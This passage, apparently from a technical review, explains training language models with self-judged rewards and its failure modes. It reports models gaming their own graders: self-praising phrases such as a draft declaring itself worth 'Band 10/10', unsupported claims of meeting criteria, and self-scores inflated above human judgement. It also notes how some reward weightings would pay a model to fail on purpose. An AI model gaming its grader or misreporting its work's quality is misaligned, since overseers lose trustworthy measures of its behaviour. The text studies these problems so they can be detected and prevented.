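The large gain on preferences came from two of the three versions of the task. When users had stated their preference, comparative evidence scored 61.6 and agreement 62.3. When the model had to infer the preference from a choice or from a description of the user, comparative evidence scored above 80 and agreement below 35. The gain also depended on updating the claims as the policy changed. In a single run with claims fixed at the start of training, the overall preference score was only 46.6, about the same as with yes-or-no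 judgement.

None of the three rewards used labels, but Ong and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose which checkpoint to test, so the table would not show a collapse late in training. In a separate experiment, they trained on the unlabelled test questions with TTRL and reported the result at the end of training. On preferences, the score fell from 44.7 to 36.5 with four votes per question and to 18.3 with sixteen. On sentiment, sixteen votes raised the score to 68.8, while four lowered it to 63.5. More votes give a more reliable estimate of the policy's most common answer, which helps only when that answer is correct.

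### When agreement is the safer reward

Agreement works best when there is one correct answer and many ways to be wrong. Suppose a policy solves a problem in 30% of attempts and spreads the other 70% evenly over fourteen wrong answers, at 5% each. A vote over a reasonably large number of attempts then picks the correct answer, even though most attempts are wrong. If 40% of the attempts gave the same wrong answer, the vote would usually pick that answer instead.

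On problems like the first, a vote can be safer than a critique from a weak judge. The reward depends only on the final result, so a solution's length, layout or confident tone can't raise it. The model also doesn't have to recognise errors in its own work, which many small models fail to do. The evidence favours short runs on varied problems that the model can often solve, using a small labelled set to decide when to stop.

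A written judgement works better than a reward for confidence or agreement when the policy's most common answer is wrong but a judge can spot the mistake. In Countdown, if only one of eight attempts gives a correct solution, a judge can check its arithmetic, while a majority vote would penalise it.

Essays and conversations have no final answer to count. If a policy writes eight essays, all eight differ, so each gets one vote. The program could group essays with similar meanings, but good essays may argue for opposite conclusions, and bad ones may share a cliché.

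The agreement reward that Ong and colleagues used for free text also teaches the policy to give its most typical advice, which is the wrong goal when a good answer depends on what a particular user wants. The frozen copy received the question and the four responses, but not the conversation that contained the user's preference. It picked the response most consistent with the others, and only exact copies of that response shared the reward. If all four responses differ, the chosen one gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.

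A program can compute self-certainty and entropy without a final answer, so it can do this as easily for an essay as for an arithmetic problem. But stock phrases raise an essay's reward because their words are predictable, while an unexpected comparison lowers it, even if the comparison is apt.

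## How training exploits the model's own judgement

A policy can learn which stock phrases its judge overrates, even though a written judgement doesn't reward a phrase merely for being predictable. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without an improvement in the quality it should measure. When a model grades itself, reward hacking can happen through the wording of its answers or through changes in how it judges them.

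In a wording exploit, the policy learns phrases that earn a higher score from the same judge. For example, it might describe its answer as thorough, or end by stating that the answer meets every criterion. This also works when the judge is frozen.

Judge drift requires a live judge, whose grading can change whenever training updates how the model writes. If training makes the model more likely to call things "complete" and "excellent" in its answers, the model may also use those words more readily when it grades. This can happen even if training never rewards the model for giving high grades.

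A developer who keeps a copy of the initial judge can measure how much of a rise in self-scores comes from drift. Let $\pi_0$ and $s_0$ be the initial policy and judge, and $\pi_1$ and $s_1$ the current ones. The rise in the average self-score is then

$$E_{\pi_1}[s_1]-E_{\pi_0}[s_0] = \bigl(E_{\pi_1}[s_0]-E_{\pi_0}[s_0]\bigr) + \bigl(E_{\pi_1}[s_1]-E_{\pi_1}[s_0]\bigr)$$

The first bracket compares new answers with old ones under the initial judge, and the second compares the two judges on the same new answers. Suppose the average self-score rises from 3.6 to 4.7, and the initial judge gives the new answers 4.3. Changes in the answers then account for 0.7 points of the rise and changes in the judge for 0.4. The 0.7 points may come from real improvement, wording that exploits the judge, or both, and self-scores cannot distinguish between them.

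### How an exploit spreads

The covariance formula for true quality also describes the spread of a phrase. Let *p* be the share of answers that contain the phrase, and let δ be the difference in average score between answers with it and answers without it. Putting "contains the phrase" in place of quality gives

$$\frac{dp}{db} = p(1-p)\,\delta$$

If δ stays constant, the odds $p/(1-p)$ grow by a factor of $e^{b\delta}$. A phrase that starts in 1% of answers and earns an extra half point reaches 7% at *b* = 4, 60% at *b* = 10 and 97% at *b* = 16. For a long time the phrase is too rare to notice in a few samples, and then it quickly spreads to most answers.

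GRPO can speed this up when the other scores are tied. Suppose fifteen of sixteen answers get a 4 and the one with the phrase gets a 4.5. The answer with the phrase then has an advantage of +3.87, and each of the others has −0.26. Saturated scores are therefore risky as well as wasteful, because even a tiny quirk in the judge's scoring can cause a very strong update when it breaks a tie.

The same arithmetic applies to any trait, such as flattery or frequent use of lists. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could show whether a phrase is spreading because the judge rewards it directly or because it occurs in better answers.

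### Self-refinement without weight updates

A wording exploit can appear without any training. In iterative self-refinement, a model writes a text, then repeatedly criticises and revises it. The weights never change, so judge drift in the sense above is impossible, but the model's judgement can still change with the text in its prompt.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays written by people. For each model, one copy judged the essay, giving advice and a score from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote it. The copies did this five times per essay. Three human raters scored each version using the same rubric as the model, without seeing the conversation behind it. No rater saw two versions of the same essay.

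GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Once the rewriting began, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas in which both sets of scores rose steadily. On depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped rising after one rewrite or later declined.

One of the published GPT-3.5 transcripts shows this happening. The judge first gave an essay about leading a school team a 5 for details, with the comment that it lacked vivid sensory description. The rewrite mostly rephrased the existing sentences, but the judge gave it an 8, with praise for its vivid description. Its feedback also listed a need for more on how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership. The next version added two closing sentences stating that the experience had shaped it,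 with no new event or thought to support them, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The model then returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered depth to 8 and details from 9 to 7. A single transcript is only an illustration, but this one contains both an unsupported claim to have met a criterion and a good deal of noise in the scores.

Pan and colleagues also had a copy of the model score each essay in a fresh conversation, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. The researchers suggest that judge and writer fall for the same shortcuts because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fresh judge was the same model too. The judge in the loop could see its own earlier advice, and it may have rewarded the essay for following it.

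The results on context fit this only in part. Judge and writer each saw either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the model's scores diverged from the human scores, and they diverged more with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one role saw more of the history than when both saw one round. Nobody has a good explanation for why unequal histories should help so much, and with 23 essays per setting, a moderate gap could have gone undetected.

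GPT-4 inflated its own scores less than GPT-3.5 did, and the scores human raters gave it rose in the later rounds. This suggests that stronger models are less prone to the problem, but the comparison covers only two models, both now old.

Self-critique training usually avoids the shared history, but it optimizes for the judge's score much more than five rewrites do. The fresh judge's scores didn't influence the essays, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable that judge would have been if the writer had been trying to raise its scores.

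### Bias that grows over ten rounds

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found a growing gap even though the model saw only the latest version and its latest feedback. They tested six models on translation, on mathematics, and on writing a text that included about 30 given words. Their measure of self-bias is the average difference between the model's score for its own output and the true score:

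$$\mathrm{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(E[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i\bigr)$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the model's score for output *i*, $E[\hat\theta_i]$ is its expected value, and $\theta_i$ is the true quality. Translations lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to a minimum score of −25. A bias of 10 therefore means that the model overrated translations by the equivalent of two major errors each, on average.

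The researchers mostly used an automatic measure as the true score. For translations from Yoruba into English, one graduate student also marked 50 outputs from each of three models before refinement and 50 after ten rounds.

| Model | Bias before refinement | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's scores did not measurably improve in any of the translations. GPT-3.5's bias rose least, but it was already close to the maximum of 25.

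In one example, the original sentence is about four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated it as four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. The human score and GPT-4's own score were both −11. After two refinements, the translation still described four rats that had developed diabetes, and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it 0, the mark for a perfect translation.

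Some of this growth may come from selection. The program kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so the self-score could never fall. If quality stays constant and each score contains independent noise, the highest of eleven scores is on average about 1.6 standard deviations too high. If the standard deviation is 4 points, which is only a guess, that would add 6.3 points, about as much as GPT-4's bias grew. A new score for the final version would remove this part of the bias. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers for DPO also tends to favor answers whose scores were too high by luck.

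In the word-inclusion task, refinement helped GPT-3.5 at first. The share of its outputs that included every required word rose from about 2% on the first attempt to about 20% by the fifth round. Its bias then jumped, and its outputs stopped improving. The model could find missing words when there were many, but had trouble when there were only a few. GPT-4 started at about 40% and had this trouble from the beginning. In terms of the generation-verification gap, refinement fixed the errors the model could detect, and the model kept rating its outputs as improving after that.

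### Over-optimising a fixed judge

Reinforcement learning changes the policy for every prompt over thousands of updates, whereas refinement changes one text at a time. The best measurements of the effects of this training come from work with separate reward models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the measured reward lowers the true reward.

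In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how the quality of a policy's answers changes over the course of training against a reward model. They could not afford enough human ratings for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they trained policies against the smaller models with PPO and scored the results with the gold model.

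The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. The gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to each experiment. Setting the derivative, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, to zero puts the peak at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

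The gain returns to zero at *e* times the peak distance, or about 2.7 times. A policy keeps 89% of the best gain at 1.5 times the peak distance and 61% at twice the peak distance. According to this formula, stopping a little late loses only a little of the gain, but training for as long as the reward rises eventually loses all of it.

Random errors alone would not produce this decline. Gao and colleagues consider a measured reward that is the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected true reward rises by

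$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

for each point of measured reward. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The policy gets less than its score suggests, but it never gets worse. A fall in true quality therefore requires something other than this simple kind of noise, such as answers that the judge overrates more and more as the policy moves away from where it started.

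A penalty for drifting from the initial policy did not raise the peak gold score. It had about the same effect on that score as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more training data did help. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence from the initial policy, and it did not exploit the reward model more.

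A frozen self-judge is in the same position as the small reward models, so the same rise and fall is likely. In *RLSR*'s Countdown experiment, the policy learned to exploit a frozen judge under three of the four prompts. But the constants from Gao and colleagues' experiments don't apply, because their reward models learned from the gold model's labels, while a self-judge learned its standards mostly from general text. With self-critique, making the policy larger also makes the judge larger. GPT-4's smaller gaps in both refinement studies are consistent with a benefit from size, though they can't show whether better writing or better judging was responsible.

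The problem also occurs in training with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. These methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but a model trained with them can still learn too much from accidental features of the training pairs.

### A reward the model chooses for itself

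The curve above assumes that the judge stays the same. If the judge changes during training, the policy has no fixed measured reward to optimize. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* warns that a self-rewarding model can reinforce its own confident mistakes, and when the policy and judge share weights, those mistakes can shift the grading too.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an experiment with no rubric, correct answers or outside reward, so almost nothing constrained the model's grading. It trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model with 2 billion parameters, for 600 steps of GRPO. The 2,400 prompts were mostly about the model itself, with questions on AI risk, consciousness and moral dilemmas. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. After each answer, the program asked the model for a reward from 0 to 9 and used the number it gave.

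In half of the 60 runs, the follow-up question was what reward the model would give its response. In the other half, the model was told that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself, and was then asked what reward it wanted. The program rewarded the rating itself only for being a valid number, however high or low it was.

All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings. Others declared love for the universe, spoke as loyal members of a political party or produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 from Alibaba, while trained versions identified themselves as anything from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China".

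In some runs, the model learned to use wording that inflated its own grade. In one, it wrote in its answer that the draft was complete, well structured and worth a full "Band 10/10". The request for a number came directly after the answer, so the model read a top grade just before it chose its reward.

The outcomes vary as one would expect if the judge's standard drifted. At first, the runs could differ only through random sampling. A judge with a fixed standard would have favoured much the same answers in every run, making the runs more alike. When the judge is the model being trained, a slightly mystical answer that happens to score well makes the model more mystical, and the changed model then scores the next answer. After 600 steps, the early chance differences could have grown into separate personalities.

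The reward for giving a valid number may also have raised grades, even though the program never favoured high ones. Before training, the model named a single number in only 71 of 248 replies to the grading question, and 42 of those numbers were 9. If the program reinforced valid replies like these, most of them would have trained the model to answer 9 as well as to give a number.

Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. The most important missing comparisons are runs with a frozen judge, which would show how much of the spread depends on shared weights, and runs with random rewards, which would show how much depends on having a judge at all. GRPO on pure noise might also push a small model in arbitrary directions. The models' claims to have feelings are weak evidence of anything, because many of the trained models answered "Yes" to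 any question. Zhong filtered out the worst of these models for one comparison. Zhong also says that a model this small is probably not a moral patient, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake.

A live judge can do much better when its task is more constrained. In *SERL* (2025), one model both writes and judges answers, and each answer's reward depends on pairwise comparisons with the others. Eight answers make 28 comparisons, so there are always 28 wins to share, and scores can't inflate across the whole group however generous the judge becomes. The judge can still prefer the wrong answers, though. *SERL* also rewards the judge for consistent verdicts. Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. The model was larger than Zhong's and the tasks were ordinary requests, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the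 effect of pairwise judging.

Another option is to separate the weights, as in *Co-RL* (Li, 2026), which trains several models at once and rewards each based on its peers' outputs. Updating one model then doesn't directly change the source of its own reward. But the peers are learning too, and they could drift together if they make the same mistakes. Li reports that mixing model families and sizes reduced these shared errors and made collapse less likely, with average gains of 3.0% to 8.6% on seven text benchmarks.

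### Warning signs in the training logs

A rising self-score does not prove that the model is improving, so developers need other measurements. The most useful is the score from a held-out evaluator, a grader that took no part in the training. The numbers below are invented to show a typical pattern. All scores are out of 5, and the spread is the average standard deviation of the self-scores within a group.

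| Step | Self-score | Initial judge | Held-out evaluator | Spread | Words per answer | Answers with the same closing sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.62 | 210 | 1% |
| 100 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.55 | 225 | 1% |
| 200 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.44 | 260 | 3% |
| 300 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 0.27 | 330 | 14% |
| 400 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 450 | 58% |
| 500 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 0.05 | 520 | 91% |

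All three scores rise by 0.3 over the first 100 steps, which is consistent with real improvement. Between steps 200 and 300, the self-score rises by another 0.3, but the held-out score doesn't change. By step 500, the policy is slightly worse than at the start, although its self-score is the highest of the run. The initial judge gives the same answers 4.6, so 1.0 of the 1.3 points gained in self-score comes from changes in the answers and 0.3 from judge drift. Most of the problem in this run is therefore the wording of the answers, which freezing the judge would not have prevented.

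Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, describes this divergence in its announcement of a method called rubric dropout. During training with rubrics, it writes, the training judge's scores keep rising while true quality declines.

A shrinking spread is harder to interpret. It can mean that the policy has become reliably good, that the scores have reached the top of the scale, or that every answer now uses the same trick. The developer can tell which by reading a few groups of answers. If the answers differ in substance but all get a 5, the judge has stopped distinguishing between them. If they are nearly identical, the policy's answers have lost their variety, as they did when majority voting collapsed.

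Longer answers are ambiguous too, because some questions need more words. Length is a clearer warning sign when it keeps growing after the held-out score has stopped rising. The study of DPO-type methods found that models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, so the sign may be most useful for small models. But in the same study, adding a correction for length to the training objective did not stop over-optimisation and may even have made it worse. A developer who controls length can therefore remove this warning sign while over-optimisation continues.

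Repeated phrases are often the most specific sign, and they are easy to find. A program can count the word sequences that appear in many answers to unrelated prompts and compare the counts with those from the initial policy. At step 300 in the table, one closing sentence appears in 14% of answers, up from 1%, which is easy to detect even though the held-out score has only stopped rising. The developer can then delete the sentence and have the judge score the answers again. If the scores drop but the answers have lost nothing useful to a reader, the sentence is a wording exploit. This test won't find an exploit that takes a different form in each answer, such as a confident tone.

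The held-out evaluator also makes errors. If it scores 200 answers per checkpoint and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.06 for each average and 0.08 for the difference between two independent averages. The rise from 3.7 to 3.8 in the table could therefore be chance, but the fall from 3.8 to 3.3 is too large for that. Reusing the same prompts at each checkpoint makes the comparison more precise. An evaluator from the same model family may also overrate the same phrases as the self-judge. Both scores would then rise together throughout the log, as they do in the first 100 steps.

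## Tying self-grading to outside evidence

A held-out evaluator can reveal that self-scores have drifted from quality, but correcting the judge requires outside evidence in the training itself, such as known answers to some of the questions, rubrics written by people, or an answer from a stronger model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used such evidence at large scale to train Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters released in 2025.

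### How Kimi K2 judges its own answers

K2's reinforcement learning combines problems in mathematics, logic and programming, which have verifiable rewards, with creative writing and open-ended questions, for which K2 judges its own answers. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), calls the second kind of reward a self-critique rubric reward.

1. Before reinforcement learning, the developers fine-tune K2 on public and in-house preference data, so that it starts with some ability to judge.
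2. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a prompt, compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics, and ranks them.
3. K2 also keeps attempting problems with verifiable rewards, and the program uses the results to update the judge.

The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Prescriptive rubrics forbid habits that could earn undeserved credit. The company's data team also writes rubrics for specific kinds of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against its own preferences.

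Suppose K2 writes eight solutions to a maths problem and three are correct. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 contain one correct and one incorrect solution. The program can identify the correct solution in each of these pairs, and could reward the judge for choosing it. *Kimi K2* doesn't specify the judge's training objective, but the solutions do come from the current policy, so the judge, unlike a frozen one, is trained on the mistakes the policy is making now.

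The policy update also differs from GRPO. For each answer, training minimises

$$\Bigl(r(y) - \bar r - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)}\Bigr)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward for the prompt and τ controls how cautious the update is. The expression is zero when the log-ratio equals $(r - \bar r)/\tau$. With τ = 1, an answer half a point above average should become 1.65 times as likely, and one that is a twentieth of a point above average 1.05 times as likely. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could make these two updates equally strong. However, this advantage disappears if the program converts K2's rankings into evenly spaced rewards, because first and second place are then equally far apart however similar the answers are.

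### Rules against praise and self-justification

An appendix to *Kimi K2* lists two prescriptive rules. An answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question, as in "Good question!", and it must not explain why it is good or how it fulfils the request.

The rule against self-justification targets the wording exploits described in the previous section, such as Zhong's model declaring its own draft worth full marks. Suppose a sentence calling the answer complete earns an extra half point, and the rule deducts a full point for it. In the formula for how a phrase spreads, δ changes from +0.5 to −0.5, so training makes the sentence rarer instead of more common. But a rule like this only covers exploits that developers have already noticed, and a model can still make an answer look thorough without saying that it is.

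K2's training has other safeguards against reward hacking. On instruction-following tasks, an extra check looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. A separately trained judge checks for factual claims that the context doesn't support. Each type of task also has a token limit, and the program cuts off and penalises answers that exceed it, which restricts how much a judge's preference for length can lengthen the policy's answers.

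According to the appendix, the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even on ambiguous questions, for two reasons. The rules penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the rubrics reward a single, decisive answer when a user asks for a recommendation. K2 may overstate its certainty partly because of its developers' own rubrics.

Neither printed rule mentions hedging, so K2 may be applying the ban on self-justification to any comment an answer contains about itself. Such comments include warnings that a date may be wrong, which are much more useful to a reader than boasts.

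### K2's results and the missing comparison

*Kimi K2* credits the method with improvements in understanding users' intentions, creative writing, complex reasoning and language comprehension. The finished model won 85.0% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard v2.0, which a language model judges, compared with 72.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next best model tested. In July 2025, after more than 3,000 user votes, Kimi K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on Chatbot Arena.

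These results cannot be credited to self-critique alone, because K2 also differs from its rivals in size, training text and fine-tuning. The developers ran controlled comparisons of other design choices, including rephrased training text and the number of attention heads, but in describing the method and its capability results, they report no run without the self-critique reward.

Two extra runs would have been informative, one with only verifiable rewards and one with self-critique added but the judge frozen after its initial fine-tuning. Comparing the second run with the full method would have shown whether training the judge on checkable problems improves K2's answers to open-ended questions.

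### From checkable tasks to subjective ones

K2's design depends on that last effect. On its website, Kimi describes updating the judge as a way of using verifiable rewards to improve estimates of rewards that can't be verified. Some carry-over is plausible, because reading a rubric carefully, spotting contradictions and noticing when an answer skips part of the question help a judge assess both proofs and essays, though maths problems can't teach it whether a joke is funny.

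Training on checkable problems could also give the judge new biases. Suppose that when two solutions to a mathematics problem differ in tone, the more confident one is correct 70% of the time. A judge rewarded for picking correct solutions will learn to favour confident ones, which helps in mathematics. It might then favour confident essays too, even though confidence may not indicate a better essay.

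The closest available test of carry-over comes from RLCER, a method that Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*. The model solves a maths problem several times and writes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant explorations. A frozen verifier checks which attempts meet each criterion. A criterion counts only if some attempts meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with reaching the correct answer.

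Suppose four of eight attempts are correct. If three of the correct attempts and one of the incorrect ones include a check by substitution, the correlation is 0.5, so the criterion counts. If two correct and two incorrect attempts have numbered steps, the correlation is zero and the program ignores the criterion. The model also earns a reward for the share of its criteria that pass this filter, which encourages it to replace criteria that every attempt now meets.

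With so few attempts, the filter lets through a lot of noise. If four of the eight attempts meet a criterion by chance, the correlation exceeds 0.2 about 24% of the time (17 of the 70 possible combinations). The harm is limited because a correct answer gets 1, an incorrect one gets −1, and the criteria add between 0 and 1. The total is therefore at most 0 for an incorrect answer and at least 1 for a correct one. The step labels in Self-Guide had no such limit, so a failed attempt could outscore a successful one.

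Sheng and colleagues report that RLCER generally did better in mathematics than training that rewarded only correct answers. They also found that the rubrics could train the model without a direct reward for correct answers. But this version still relied on outside evidence, because it used known answers to determine which criteria counted.

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compares RLCER with its own method and with rubrics from models that had no special training in writing them. The same Qwen judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, applied all the rubrics. The first three columns show the judge's accuracy at ranking answers in RewardBench 2, a test of judges. The last column shows the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests.

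| Source of the rubrics | Judging mathematics | Judging safety | Judging focus on the question | Policy on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted only | 38.1 | 25.0 | 30.2 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted only | 34.4 | 39.1 | 35.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B trained with RLCER | 52.2 | 48.3 | 51.9 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B trained with EvoLM | 54.0 | 43.5 | 54.4 | 42.2 |

RLCER learns only from tasks with known answers, yet its rubrics improved the judging of safety and focus by more than 20 points over the prompted Qwen model's rubrics. This is good evidence that some judging skill carries over to other tasks. But RLCER's policy scored 8.7 points lower on open-ended requests than the policy trained with the prompted model's rubrics. Part of this gap may arise because the need for known answers left RLCER's policy with less training on open-ended requests.

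*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging about carry-over. It reports that models trained to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. Those models learned to solve problems, whereas K2's judge learns to judge solutions, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, if skill at finding answers doesn't extend to judging proofs, developers need direct evidence before assuming that skill at judging mathematics extends to judging fiction.

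### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

The model DeepSeekMath-V2 writes and assesses proofs. Its developers first trained a verifier to read a proof, list any problems and give a score of 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are minor errors or gaps, and 0 if there is a fatal flaw. To train it, they collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The verifier's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the mathematicians' score.

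This reward has a loophole because the verifier can score a flawed proof correctly while inventing the flaws. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, and the developers used those scores to train a meta-verifier. It checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score, and the developers multiply the verifier's reward by its rating. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and this quality measurement, so the figures may overstate the improvement.

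The developers then trained a proof generator, starting from the verifier's weights. They had noticed that a generator asked to write and analyse a proof in one response tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. This is similar to the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated their own code in the response that contained it. The generator now writes a proof followed by an analysis with its own score $s'$, and earns

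$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m$$

if both parts have the required format. Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof and *m* is the meta-verification score for the generator's analysis. The table assumes a faithful analysis, with *m* = 1. The last column shows what would happen if the model instead earned a bonus for scoring itself highly, with a total of $0.76\,s + 0.24\,s'$.

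| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward for accuracy | Reward for a high self-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A reward for high self-scores favours claiming a perfect score even when the proof is flawed, so a model trained on it would soon claim one every time. The bonus would then be the same for every answer and cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean, and the self-scores would convey no information. The accuracy reward favours admitting a flaw over claiming a perfect score. A model that finds a flaw can earn 0.24 by reporting it, or 1.00 by fixing it first.

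The relative weights also matter. Suppose a proof has probability *p* of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. If the model claims a score of 1, its expected reward is *p*. If it claims 0, its expected reward is 0.76*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*), or 0.24 + 0.52*p*. A deliberately hopeless proof with a claimed score of 0 earns 0.24, so a genuine attempt is always at least as good. If the weights were swapped, the model could do better by failing on purpose and claiming 0, because the hopeless proof would earn 0.76, while a genuine attempt with a 60% chance of success would earn at most 0.60 on average.

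The two expected rewards are equal at *p* = 0.5. Above that, claiming a perfect score gives the highest expected reward, whether the model is 55% or 99% sure. The reward therefore trains the model to judge whether a proof is more likely right than wrong, but not to express how sure it is.

After training, Shao and colleagues had the model attempt each problem in a set of olympiad proposals 32 times and choose the proof it scored highest. The chosen proofs scored well above the average attempt, but the verifier assigned those scores. The competition results are stronger evidence because mathematicians graded them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

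These results needed a large search. The program started with 64 proofs per problem, generated 64 analyses of each, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The experiments don't separate the contribution of the self-assessment reward from that of the verifier or the search.

Training also relied less directly on human evidence as it went on. In the last two rounds, the program labelled new proofs automatically by running several analyses of each and using meta-verification to check the reported flaws. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

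Running the verifier many times helps when it catches a flaw only occasionally. If each independent analysis has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, 64 analyses will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier cannot recognise the flaw, more analyses won't help, and the next verifier will train on a flawed proof labelled as correct.

### Rubrics that must rank answers correctly

EvoLM, the method that Li and colleagues compared with RLCER, trains rubrics without expert labels. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters writes both the answers and the rubrics, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge applies them. The program gives the judge a better answer $a^+$ and a worse answer $a^-$ to the same question. The rubric then earns

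$$R = 0.7\,\bigl(J(a^+) - J(a^-)\bigr) + 0.3\,f$$

where *J* is the judge's score between 0 and 1, and *f* is 1 if the rubric has a valid format. If the judge gives the better answer 0.8 and the worse one 0.3, the rubric earns 0.65. If the scores are the other way round, it earns −0.05. Training alternates between 50 steps for the policy and 50 for the rubric writer.

The program needs a label for which answer is better. EvoLM's main version labels a current answer as better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier, on the assumption that the policy improves with time. Freezing the judge stops it and the rubric writer from adapting to each other, but nothing outside the model confirms that the newer answer is better. If the policy gets worse, training could therefore reinforce the decline, as with *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

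On twelve benchmarks, the policy trained with EvoLM averaged 69.3%, compared with 66.7% for one trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics. Almost all of this lead comes from HumanEval+, a programming test, on which the policies scored 86.2% and 58.7%. On the other eleven benchmarks, they averaged 67.7% and 67.4%. The 58.7% isn't typical of GPT-4.1's rubrics, since a policy trained with the *Rubrics as Rewards* method, which also used rubrics from GPT-4.1 and the same small judge, scored 77.4% on HumanEval+.

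The rubrics became more concrete, as the share of criteria that contained a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. In one geometry problem, the rubric put 80% of its weight on the answer being 144. Increasing the judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters raised its ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 46.0% to 67.6%, but the policy's average score hardly changed (69.3% and 69.0%). This is explained in part by the concrete criteria, which even a small judge can check easily.

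But the model has to solve the problem before it can write such a rubric. If it gets the answer wrong, the rubric will require the wrong answer, even if responses are easy to check against it.

EvoLM's rubrics also worked on tasks unlike those in training. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and expert-written rubrics to decide which of two long answers to a medical or research question was better. With EvoLM's rubrics, the small judge agreed with these decisions on 58.4% of the medical pairs and 59.3% of the research pairs. With rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote, it agreed on 52.5% and 51.0%. Guessing would give about 50%, and even with EvoLM's rubrics the judge was wrong on roughly two pairs in five.

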